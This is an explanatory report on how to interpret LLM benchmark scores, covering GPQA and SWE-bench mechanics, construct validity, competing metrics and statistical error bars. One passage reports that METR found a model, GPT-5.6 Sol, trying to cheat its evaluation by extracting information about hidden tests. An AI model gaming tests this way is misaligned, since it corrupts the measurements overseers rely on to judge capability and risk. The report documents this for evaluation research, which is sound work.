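# How to read LLM benchmark scores: what a score measures and what it leaves out

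## What is a benchmark, and in what sense is it an instrument?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Most of the models in this report are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text, including computer code, in reply to what a user types. When a company releases one, the announcement usually includes a table of percentage scores in areas such as graduate-level science and software engineering. The procedure behind each score has quite a few parts, and the easiest way to see them is to follow two tasks from start to score.

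### A science question

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists in those fields wrote the questions so that a quick web search would not be enough to answer them. A typical physics question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy differences, and the solver picks the difference large enough to tell the states apart. Solving it requires the uncertainty principle (the shorter a state lives, the less precisely its energy is defined) and a line of arithmetic.

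Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from an open-source collection of ready-made tests, documents one way to run the benchmark. The *harness*, the software that feeds tasks to a model and records the results, puts each question and its options into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model must reply with the word "ANSWER" and then a letter. By default, it may reason in writing first, and the harness gives it every question four times. The *grader* is whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct, in this case simple code that compares the letter with an answer key. The *metric*, the rule that turns the grader's verdicts into one number, is accuracy. In a December 2025 run with one attempt per question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 129 of 198 questions correctly, a score of 65.2%.

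### A software bug

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its tasks from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and dropped any that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

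For each task, the model gets the text of the original report, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix. On average, the code has 438,000 lines in some 3,000 files, and the human fix changed about 33 lines. In one task from SymPy, a library for algebra, the report shows a function that crashes on a particular fraction because the code reads a variable before giving it a value. The model has to find the fault and write a patch.

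It does so without seeing the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and should now pass. For the SymPy task, such a test gives the function the same fraction and checks that it returns the right expression. The second group contains regression tests, a median of 51 per task, which already passed before the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets no credit, just like an empty patch. The metric is the share of tasks resolved.

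Here, unlike with the science question, somebody has to decide how the model gets at those 3,000 files. In the original experiments, a search program picked out some files and the model answered once. Now the model usually works inside a *scaffold*, software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a loop in which it can open a file, change it, run something, look at the result and repeat. The terminology is inconsistent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this an "agent harness" and uses "evaluation harness" for the software that administers the test. More importantly, the guide says that a test of an agent measures the model and its scaffold working together. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but a sound grader checks whether the reservation is in the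 database.

### What the number estimates

Put the parts together and a benchmark score has a fairly exact meaning:

*score ≈ the probability that this model succeeds, given these tasks, this grader and this setup*

*Setup* covers everything apart from the model that affects the result, such as the prompt, the scaffold, the company whose servers run the model, and the limits on time and the amount of text. The sign is ≈ because a run only samples the probability. Models do not give the same answer every time, so each task has its own success rate. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and a model solves one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. The probability behind the score is 70%, but any single run will score 0%, 50% or 100%. Different success rates can also produce the same score. A model could score 70% on a long test by always solving the same 70% of the tasks or by solving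 every task 70% of the time, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model.

"Scientific reasoning" and "software engineering" appear nowhere in the formula. They are names that people give to the tasks.

### The comparison with instruments

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) proposed treating benchmarks the way other sciences treat their measuring devices. They observed that nobody reports a mass or a length without some idea of how small a difference the scale or ruler can detect, while AI researchers routinely compare two systems on a dataset without asking whether the dataset can distinguish them. The analogy between benchmarks and instruments works well for four properties that every instrument has.

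A thermometer hanging in the sun responds to sunlight as well as to air temperature. Similarly, a model's score on GPQA Diamond depends on whether it formats its answers correctly as well as on how much chemistry and physics it knows. Blind guessing among the four options gives 25%, yet Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model makers, recorded 13% to 15% for three older models. These models put their answers in the wrong form, and the grader gave no points for that. Formatting hardly affects the scores of strong models, but it outweighed knowledge in the scores of those three.

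Like any measuring instrument, a benchmark can be too coarse to detect a difference, or it can give inconsistent readings. A metre stick is too coarse to show whether one sheet of paper is thicker than another. A cheap micrometer can register a hundredth of a millimetre, but it may give a different reading each time for the same sheet. Welty and colleagues looked for both faults in a benchmark of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Four published systems had scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but none of the differences was statistically significant after accounting for disagreement among the human raters, although the order stayed the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes researchers still declaring one method better than another because it gets 7.4 instead of 7.2 from a grader that is itself a language model, on a test whose resolution almost nobody reports. Adding more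 questions does not remove all of this error, because part of it comes from how a particular grader treats a particular system, and that part shrinks only with more graders.

A benchmark works only within a limited range, just as a bathroom scale is no use for weighing a letter or a lorry. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench, or about 45 tasks, and at scores that low a modest improvement in a model is very hard to see. GPQA Diamond now has the opposite problem. Artificial Analysis' public results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so there are only about seven questions on which a later model could do better. A test can run out of range even when it does not report a percentage. The research group METR measures a model's ability by the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete. It estimated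 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could put an upper limit on the estimate.

Calibrating an instrument means checking its readings against something known, under stated conditions. Benchmarks are usually checked against people. On GPQA, experts with doctorates score about 65% and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, and these results give a figure like 80% its meaning. The expert figure is somewhat imprecise, since Inspect Evals gives it as 65% in one place and 69.7% in another. The human reference for SWE-bench is even less precise. OpenAI had 93 developers review a large sample of the tasks and estimate how long each repair would take an experienced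 engineer, and they put most at under an hour. These are estimates rather than measured times, and they assume the engineer finds the solution.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A benchmark score depends on how the model was tested, so one model can get very different scores without any of them being a mistake. Copper, by contrast, melts at 1,085 °C, and a laboratory that gets a different figure looks for its mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Scores can also differ on multiple-choice tests. Anthropic announced 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI could not determine the reason, since testers often leave out the prompt and settings they used.

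This complicates the comparison with instruments but perhaps doesn't defeat it, because engineers also use quantities defined by how they are measured. The Rockwell hardness of a steel is based on how deep a specified point sinks into it under a specified load, and the reading can't be interpreted without the letter that identifies the procedure. In metrology, changing the procedure makes a new instrument, and Welty and colleagues apply this rule to AI. By that rule, "65% on GPQA Diamond" is an incomplete reading without the test setup.

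A more serious difference between benchmarks and thermometers is that developers know which tests the public will look at and train their models towards them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares public benchmarks to selection exams and concludes that scores remain useful but need auditing before anyone relies on them. Recently, models have also begun to interfere with the measurement themselves. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had tried to cheat, including by extracting information about hidden tests. The time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, about 71 if they were excluded, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

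### How scores came to matter

People benchmarked computers before they benchmarked AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the practice to "computer selection", in which people ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy.

AI took it over in the 1980s, under pressure from a funder. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe a field that had promised too much and lost most of its money. At DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, a programme manager proposed in 1985 that research teams should compete for the highest accuracy on data they had not seen before. The first contest, in March 1987, was in speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. The firm BBN entered a statistical one, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb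 engineering", and it won narrowly. A year later, against a larger field, the statistical approach won easily. (Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) has the 1987 result helping to bring on the "AI winter", the collapse in funding. Koch and Peterson put the winter first, which fits better with an agency that was already short of money and wanted proof of a return.)

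The surviving documents make the first result look less reliable than the legend suggests. The organisers standardised much of the test, and Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* specifies the model of headset microphone and a room without background speech. But each site could use its own scoring software. Pallett's follow-up memo, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, records that the two teams also used different recordings. BBN's system transcribed 100 sentences from four speakers whose voices it had trained on, while Carnegie Mellon's transcribed 100 others from ten speakers, which is normally harder. Three live speakers visited both sites, so the tests partly overlapped, but some of that narrow win may have come from these differences in setup. Standard scoring software arrived in October 1987, and by June 1988 there was one set of 300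 sentences for every kind of system.

The next landmark is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that many online workers helped compile by 2010, according to Princeton Engineering. In its 2012 annual competition, an eight-layer neural network beat the other image classifiers by a wide margin, and the field switched to the deep learning methods that led to today's language models. By then, researchers normally justified a new idea by setting a benchmark record. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning.

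Scores are now used well beyond research. Chief executives cite them to shareholders. Buyers use them to choose models, much as they once used benchmarks to choose computers, and Artificial Analysis plots GPQA Diamond scores against the cost per task and shades the "most attractive quadrant". These uses invite the suspicion, reflected in the title of *More than Marketing?* (2024), that scores are only marketing. Developers also use scores in decisions about safety. In 2024 OpenAI counted SWE-bench among the tests that would show whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk for acting autonomously. A score that was too low could therefore hide a danger, which is partly why the company paid for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of 500 tasks. It stopped using that version in February 2026 after an audit found faulty tasks and leaked answers.

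The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. The mistake was to break the statistical rule that test data should stay locked away, because anyone who can consult it repeatedly will end up fitting a model to it. Pallett had worried about this in 1987, when he noted that heavy reuse of the test sentences would amount to training on them. Machine learning researchers put their test sets online for anyone to download and competed on them for years. Hardt says this should have failed in theory, but he thinks it worked anyway, at least for ranking models.

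## Does a score measure the ability it is named after?

A benchmark can rank models correctly and still measure something other than the ability it is named after. Psychologists faced this problem earlier, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Researchers who study AI benchmarks have since adopted it.

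### An idea from psychology

A construct is an attribute, such as cheerfulness or the ability to plan experiments, that a tester assumes people have and show in their answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct.

Simpler checks are enough when a test can be compared with something definite. An employer can test applicants, wait, and see whether the high scorers do better in the job. This checks predictive validity, or concurrent validity if the tester collects both measurements at about the same time. Someone hiring a typist can have applicants type the kind of text the job involves, and then only needs to check that the sample is fair (content validity). Anxiety has no such definite standard, because even a psychiatrist's opinion is a fallible measurement and could be worse than the test.

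Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Using the test only to predict sweating raises no dispute, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety is open to question, because it might measure academic ambition instead. To decide between these explanations, the tester looks for facts that would differ depending on which is right. Scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The full set of relations that a theory predicts around a construct is its "nomological network", and the case for a test grows as more of those relations are confirmed.

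How well a score measures the ability it is named after is a matter of degree, which can sometimes be roughly estimated. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that needs an inventive solution, then creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36%. Creativity's share is therefore between 36% and 84%, which is a very wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

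Even the thermometer had to be validated this way. People started with a sense of hot and cold, which a column of mercury doesn't obviously measure. But the column roughly agreed with touch, different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at the same point on it. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why, and by then people trusted thermometers over their sense of touch.

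### From an ability to a set of tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models by treating a benchmark as a chain from phenomenon (the paper's word for the construct) to task to metric to claim. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are short word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the key. The claim is whatever somebody concludes from the score about the model's reasoning.

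The chain can already go wrong at the phenomenon, if it is really two skills. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A model that misreads who gave apples to whom loses the same point as one that reads the problem correctly and reasons badly. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out the same problem in human tests, where a low maths score may reflect poor reading as well as weak maths if students often misread the questions. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it demands. They still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but have reservations about extending the result to logical reasoning.

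A benchmark can also define its phenomenon clearly but test it with an unrepresentative set of tasks. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students that has become a popular test for models. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore gives almost no evidence of how it handles awkward numbers, and Bean and colleagues warn that it would not predict performance on larger ones, where language models struggle. This gap is hard to notice from reading the problems one at a time, because each is sound on its own.

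### One test with three winners

Even with the phenomenon and the tasks fixed, the metric can change the message. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. The firm then computes three numbers from the same set of replies:

*accuracy = correct ÷ all questions*

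*hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)*

*net score = correct − wrong, per 100 questions*

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, one model led on net score and another on accuracy. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

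The hallucination rate is the easiest of the three to misread. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would be natural to conclude that most of what this model says is false. But the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. To get from the rate to the number of wrong answers, one also needs the accuracy:

*wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − correct answers per 100)*

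If GPT-6.2 Astra got 68 questions in 100 right, like Fable 5.1, a rate of 59% would mean about 19 wrong answers. If it got only 50 right, it would mean about 30. Accuracy matters much less for Gemini 4 Argon, because 4% of the questions it didn't get right is at most about four in 100. Its net score was no higher than the third-placed model's 46, so with so few wrong answers, it must have got fewer than half the questions right. It therefore gave between two and four wrong answers per 100.

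The same arithmetic fills in most of the picture for the three leaders. The figures are approximate, since the published ones are rounded.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 | under 50 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 | 50 or more |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 or lower |

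Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, and its hallucination rate is even higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. It missed only 32 questions, but it gave a wrong answer to about 22 of them when it could have declined. Somebody who relies on a model's answers may care more about the share of those answers that are wrong, which is roughly 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Carbon. That share isn't one of the three metrics, although it is probably what most people think "hallucination rate" means.

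A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a perfect 0%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Using the net score means judging that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good. On the figures above, Fable 5.1 would beat Carbon if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. That weighting might suit someone brainstorming for a quiz. For someone checking drug interactions, a wrong answer could easily be ten times as bad as a right one is good. Fable 5.1 would then fall far behind, and Argon might be the best choice despite its many refusals.

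### When the claim outgrows the test

People can also attach a new claim to a benchmark without changing its questions. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, was introduced as a measure of knowledge acquired during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and some similar benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", which the original MMLU paper had never claimed.

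In September 2026, people argued over whether a high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason like a human. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently a system learns the skills to solve them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used on average about half as many actions per level as human solvers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. The foundation that runs the benchmark called Astra the best model it had tested, but said that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

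Both sides of this dispute can be right about the score. It is strong evidence that Astra learns new puzzles quickly, a remarkable ability that the benchmark was built to test. Whether it is evidence of AGI depends on what else AGI includes. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same kind of disagreement about tests of aggressiveness. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

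### A review of 445 benchmarks

These examples may not be typical, but Bean and colleagues looked at how benchmarks are built more widely. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". An article also had to report results from a test of what models can do, rather than their speed or energy use. The test had to work with text or images and be new or substantially changed. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the articles on every criterion except novelty and cut the number to 522. Compared with human decisions on 50 articles, its decisions had an F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, of 84%. Finally, 29 expert reviewers checked the 522 by hand and kept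 445.

One reviewer read each article and answered 21 questions about its phenomenon, tasks, metric and claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the sorting. For 46 randomly chosen articles, two people each completed the whole process. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages below therefore show roughly what is common and what is rare, but their decimals aren't very reliable.

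Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions (47.8%), such as that of "harmlessness" in AI alignment benchmarks. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, as in GSM8K.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many used artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever tasks are easy to get, was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% drew at least some of their tasks at random from a range they had defined in advance, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.

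Of these articles, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a key, and 17.1% at least partly by using a language model as judge. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other 84%, readers can't tell from the comparison whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. All of the articles proposed a way to measure something, but only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured it. About a third compared their results with another benchmark of the same phenomenon, which is the most basic part of a nomological network.

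Bean and colleagues turned the findings into eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what it excludes and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If models must answer in a strict format, for instance, check how many points the format costs them.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the benchmark is meant to cover, and include variations that are known to trip up language models, such as reworded questions.
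4. When reusing an older dataset, say so, discuss its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, by checking for it and keeping some tasks private.
6. Use statistics to compare models, and report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability in question or for some unrelated reason.
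8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity by explaining why these tasks and this metric stand for the phenomenon and how it matters in real applications.

Some of this advice conflicts. The tasks in SWE-bench are real software repairs, so they combine reading a report, searching thousands of files and writing code. A test that isolated any one of these skills would be less like the work. Bean and colleagues accept that such trade-offs are unavoidable. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole checklist, but they want benchmark builders to publish it and explain whatever they skipped.

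The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This gap matters for anyone reading a company's launch announcement. AA-Omniscience, for example, came from a company. There is no obvious reason to think that company benchmarks are more carefully validated on average, though some may well be.

### Tests made for people

According to the review, 38.2% of benchmarks took tasks from human exams and other existing sources. Developers also give models whole exams. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on American university and law school admission tests with the distribution of human scores. Other researchers have given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues think it is a basic error to read the results as measurements of human traits. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor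 to a robot arm, which has no pulse even though the monitor may display a number.

Their argument rests on how psychologists construct a test. In a simple model of a personality questionnaire, the answer to one question is

*X = α + λξ + ε*

where ξ is the person's true level of a trait such as extraversion, α is a baseline for that question and ε is noise. The "loading" λ expresses how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate the loadings from the answers of many people and throw out questions that don't behave. If the test is to mean the same thing in a second group, the question has to relate to the trait in the same way there, a property called measurement invariance. It can fail between two human populations, for example when a questionnaire crosses from one language into another. A language model was never part of any group on which psychologists calibrated these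 tests, so nobody can assume that the loadings carry over.

A model can score like a fairly typical human on a personality questionnaire while ignoring what the statements say. On one common questionnaire, people rate 12 statements per trait from 1 to 5, and their average score lies between 2.89 and 3.66 depending on the trait. If a model answers "strongly agree" to everything, it gets a 5 for agreeing that it is outgoing and a 1 for agreeing that it is quiet, because that statement is scored in reverse. The average is 3, as it would be for any other constant answer. Sühr and colleagues report that even some of the larger models seem to answer in a similar way. They borrow a standard from Meehl, the co-author of the 1955 paper, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger" of being refuted. By that standard, a human-like average is a very weak test of the theory that a model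 has a human-like personality.

The objection is much stronger for personality than for knowledge. A question about whether one is outgoing has no correct answer, whereas a chemistry question has the same correct answer whoever solves it, so a model that reliably gets such chemistry questions right can at least answer questions of that kind. It is doubtful whether the model also has the other abilities that usually come with passing an exam. A person who passes a law exam can probably also keep track of the facts a client gives over a long meeting, but we need separate evidence that a model can.

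Even for humans, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, because few psychologists ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a whole network of relations. This makes it less surprising that AI researchers neglect construct validity, and it weakens any plan to fix AI testing by simply copying psychology.

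The 1955 paper itself offers a good practical reply to Sühr and colleagues. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate wooden blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, an insurer could give a dozen models a law exam and then count their mistakes on a few hundred of its own claims. If the models with better exam results made fewer mistakes, the insurer could use the exam to choose its next model without deciding whether any of them "understands" law. Sühr and colleagues have little reason to object, since they say that human test scores are meaningful to the extent that they predict behaviour. But they deny that a correlation found in people can be assumed to hold for models, so the insurer would have to check it by counting the models' mistakes.

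Prediction without a construct also works only where somebody has checked the correlation, and Cronbach and Meehl observed that people who use tests in practice usually have to forecast something new. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweaty palms can't say much about how a client will cope with a divorce. To forecast that, the counsellor needs a general idea of anxiety and evidence that the test measures it. Most buyers of AI models are in the same position, because nobody has correlated their tasks with any benchmark. This is one reason some researchers use statistical models to extract a few underlying abilities from many scores.

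A correlation can also weaken over time. Cronbach and Meehl discuss teachers who coach pupils for an intelligence test. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves the pupils' school work along with their scores, but it has poor validity if the coaching raises only the scores. Developers routinely coach their models for well-known benchmarks, so the insurer's correlation might hold for this year's models and fail for next year's. The insurer would have to check its claims files again to find out.

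## How much would a score change if the test were run again?

Even a valid test gives a slightly different score each time. In the December 2025 run described earlier, GPT-5.1 answered 129 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If it took the same test the next day, it might get 125 right, or 134, because a language model picks its words partly at random. If the specialists behind GPQA had written 198 other questions of the same kind, some would have been easier for the model and some harder. A score therefore has two sources of error, the choice of tasks and the randomness of each attempt.

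Which source of error matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide to AI evaluation. Its announcement of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and only the randomness of the attempts makes it uncertain. "Generalized accuracy" is how well the model would do on the much larger set of similar questions, and both sources of error affect it. Most people who quote a score care about generalized accuracy, since hardly anyone needs a model to answer those 198 questions.

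### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a huge, unseen pool of similar questions. The statistics of opinion polls then apply. If a model attempts *n* tasks once each and solves a share *p* of them, then

*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the average over endless repetitions with fresh tasks each time, so it covers both sources of error. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or about 2.8 points. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% interval, and about 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value. The table uses the sizes of GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line.

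| Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 198 | 2.8 points | 80% ± 5.6 |
| 80% | 500 | 1.8 points | 80% ± 3.5 |
| 60% | 66 | 6.0 points | 60% ± 12 |

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The error in the last row makes it hard to compare the best models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%, so first and third place are about two tasks apart.

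The formula can also make a score look more precise than it is. It assumes the *n* tasks are independent, but benchmark builders often write several questions about the same thing. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get many of its questions wrong. When Miller corrected for this on real results, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench may have a milder version of the problem, since all its tasks come from 12 projects.

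Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend other methods. The problem is clearest when a model gets a perfect score. If a model solves 66 tasks out of 66, the formula gives an error of zero, but a model that fails 4% of such tasks would still solve all 66 in about one run out of 15.

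Bean and colleagues found in their review that benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample. The standard error doesn't include the error from an unrepresentative choice of tasks, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of the score's uncertainty.

### Which error more runs can reduce

Testers often run each task several times and average the results. For *K* attempts per task, Miller splits the squared standard error (the variance) into two parts:

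*variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts ÷ K) ÷ n*

The first part arises because some tasks are harder for the model than others, so a different sample would have a different mix of easy and hard tasks. It doesn't depend on *K*, because more attempts give a more precise estimate of how hard these tasks are but no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

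In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. Compared with one attempt at each question, two attempts reduce the variance of the score by a third, six reduce it by five ninths, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a 198-question test, the interval around a score of 50% would shrink from ±7 points to ±4 at best.

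Real agents can gain even less from repetition. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports testing a small coding agent on 128 tasks in two separate sessions, with four attempts per task each time. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so chance made a difference on only 35. Variation between attempts made up 34% of the variance that the simple formula gives, and the rest came from differences between tasks. From these figures, one can calculate that the agent's score of about 20% is accurate to ±2 points if only these 128 tasks matter, but only to about ±5.9 points as an estimate for similar tasks in general. Repeating the same tasks endlessly would reduce that wider margin only to about ±5.6 points.

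A common mistake is to count each attempt at a task as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 results as 400 tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3. The incorrect figure keeps shrinking with more attempts, so an evaluator with a large computing budget can get a misleadingly narrow confidence interval from 20 tasks.

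Leaderboards may also show a margin that covers only one of the two errors. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* gives a margin for each Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, which reflects run-to-run variance according to its methodology note. That margin is legitimate for benchmark accuracy, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 66 tasks. Conversely, NIST points out that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide if the evaluator only wants to know about the fixed set of questions. Two models can differ significantly on that set without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

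NIST suggests fitting a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. When it tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, it got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but the method required more assumptions. The method also separates the two sources of error for each group of tasks. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. Their results on the penguin set varied less between attempts but more between questions, so repeated attempts would help less there. None of this is standard practice yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asks for comments on a separate draft guide, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

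### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary from run to run. They tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

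Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, for instance, averaged 31.4%, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The best and worst of ten runs are usually further apart than two ordinary runs, so the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, is a better guide. Its median was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. If a developer runs the old and new versions once each and the new one scores 2 points higher, the difference may be due to chance.

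Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a typical team needs about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points on these 500 tasks. To have the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement, it needs 36 runs of each.

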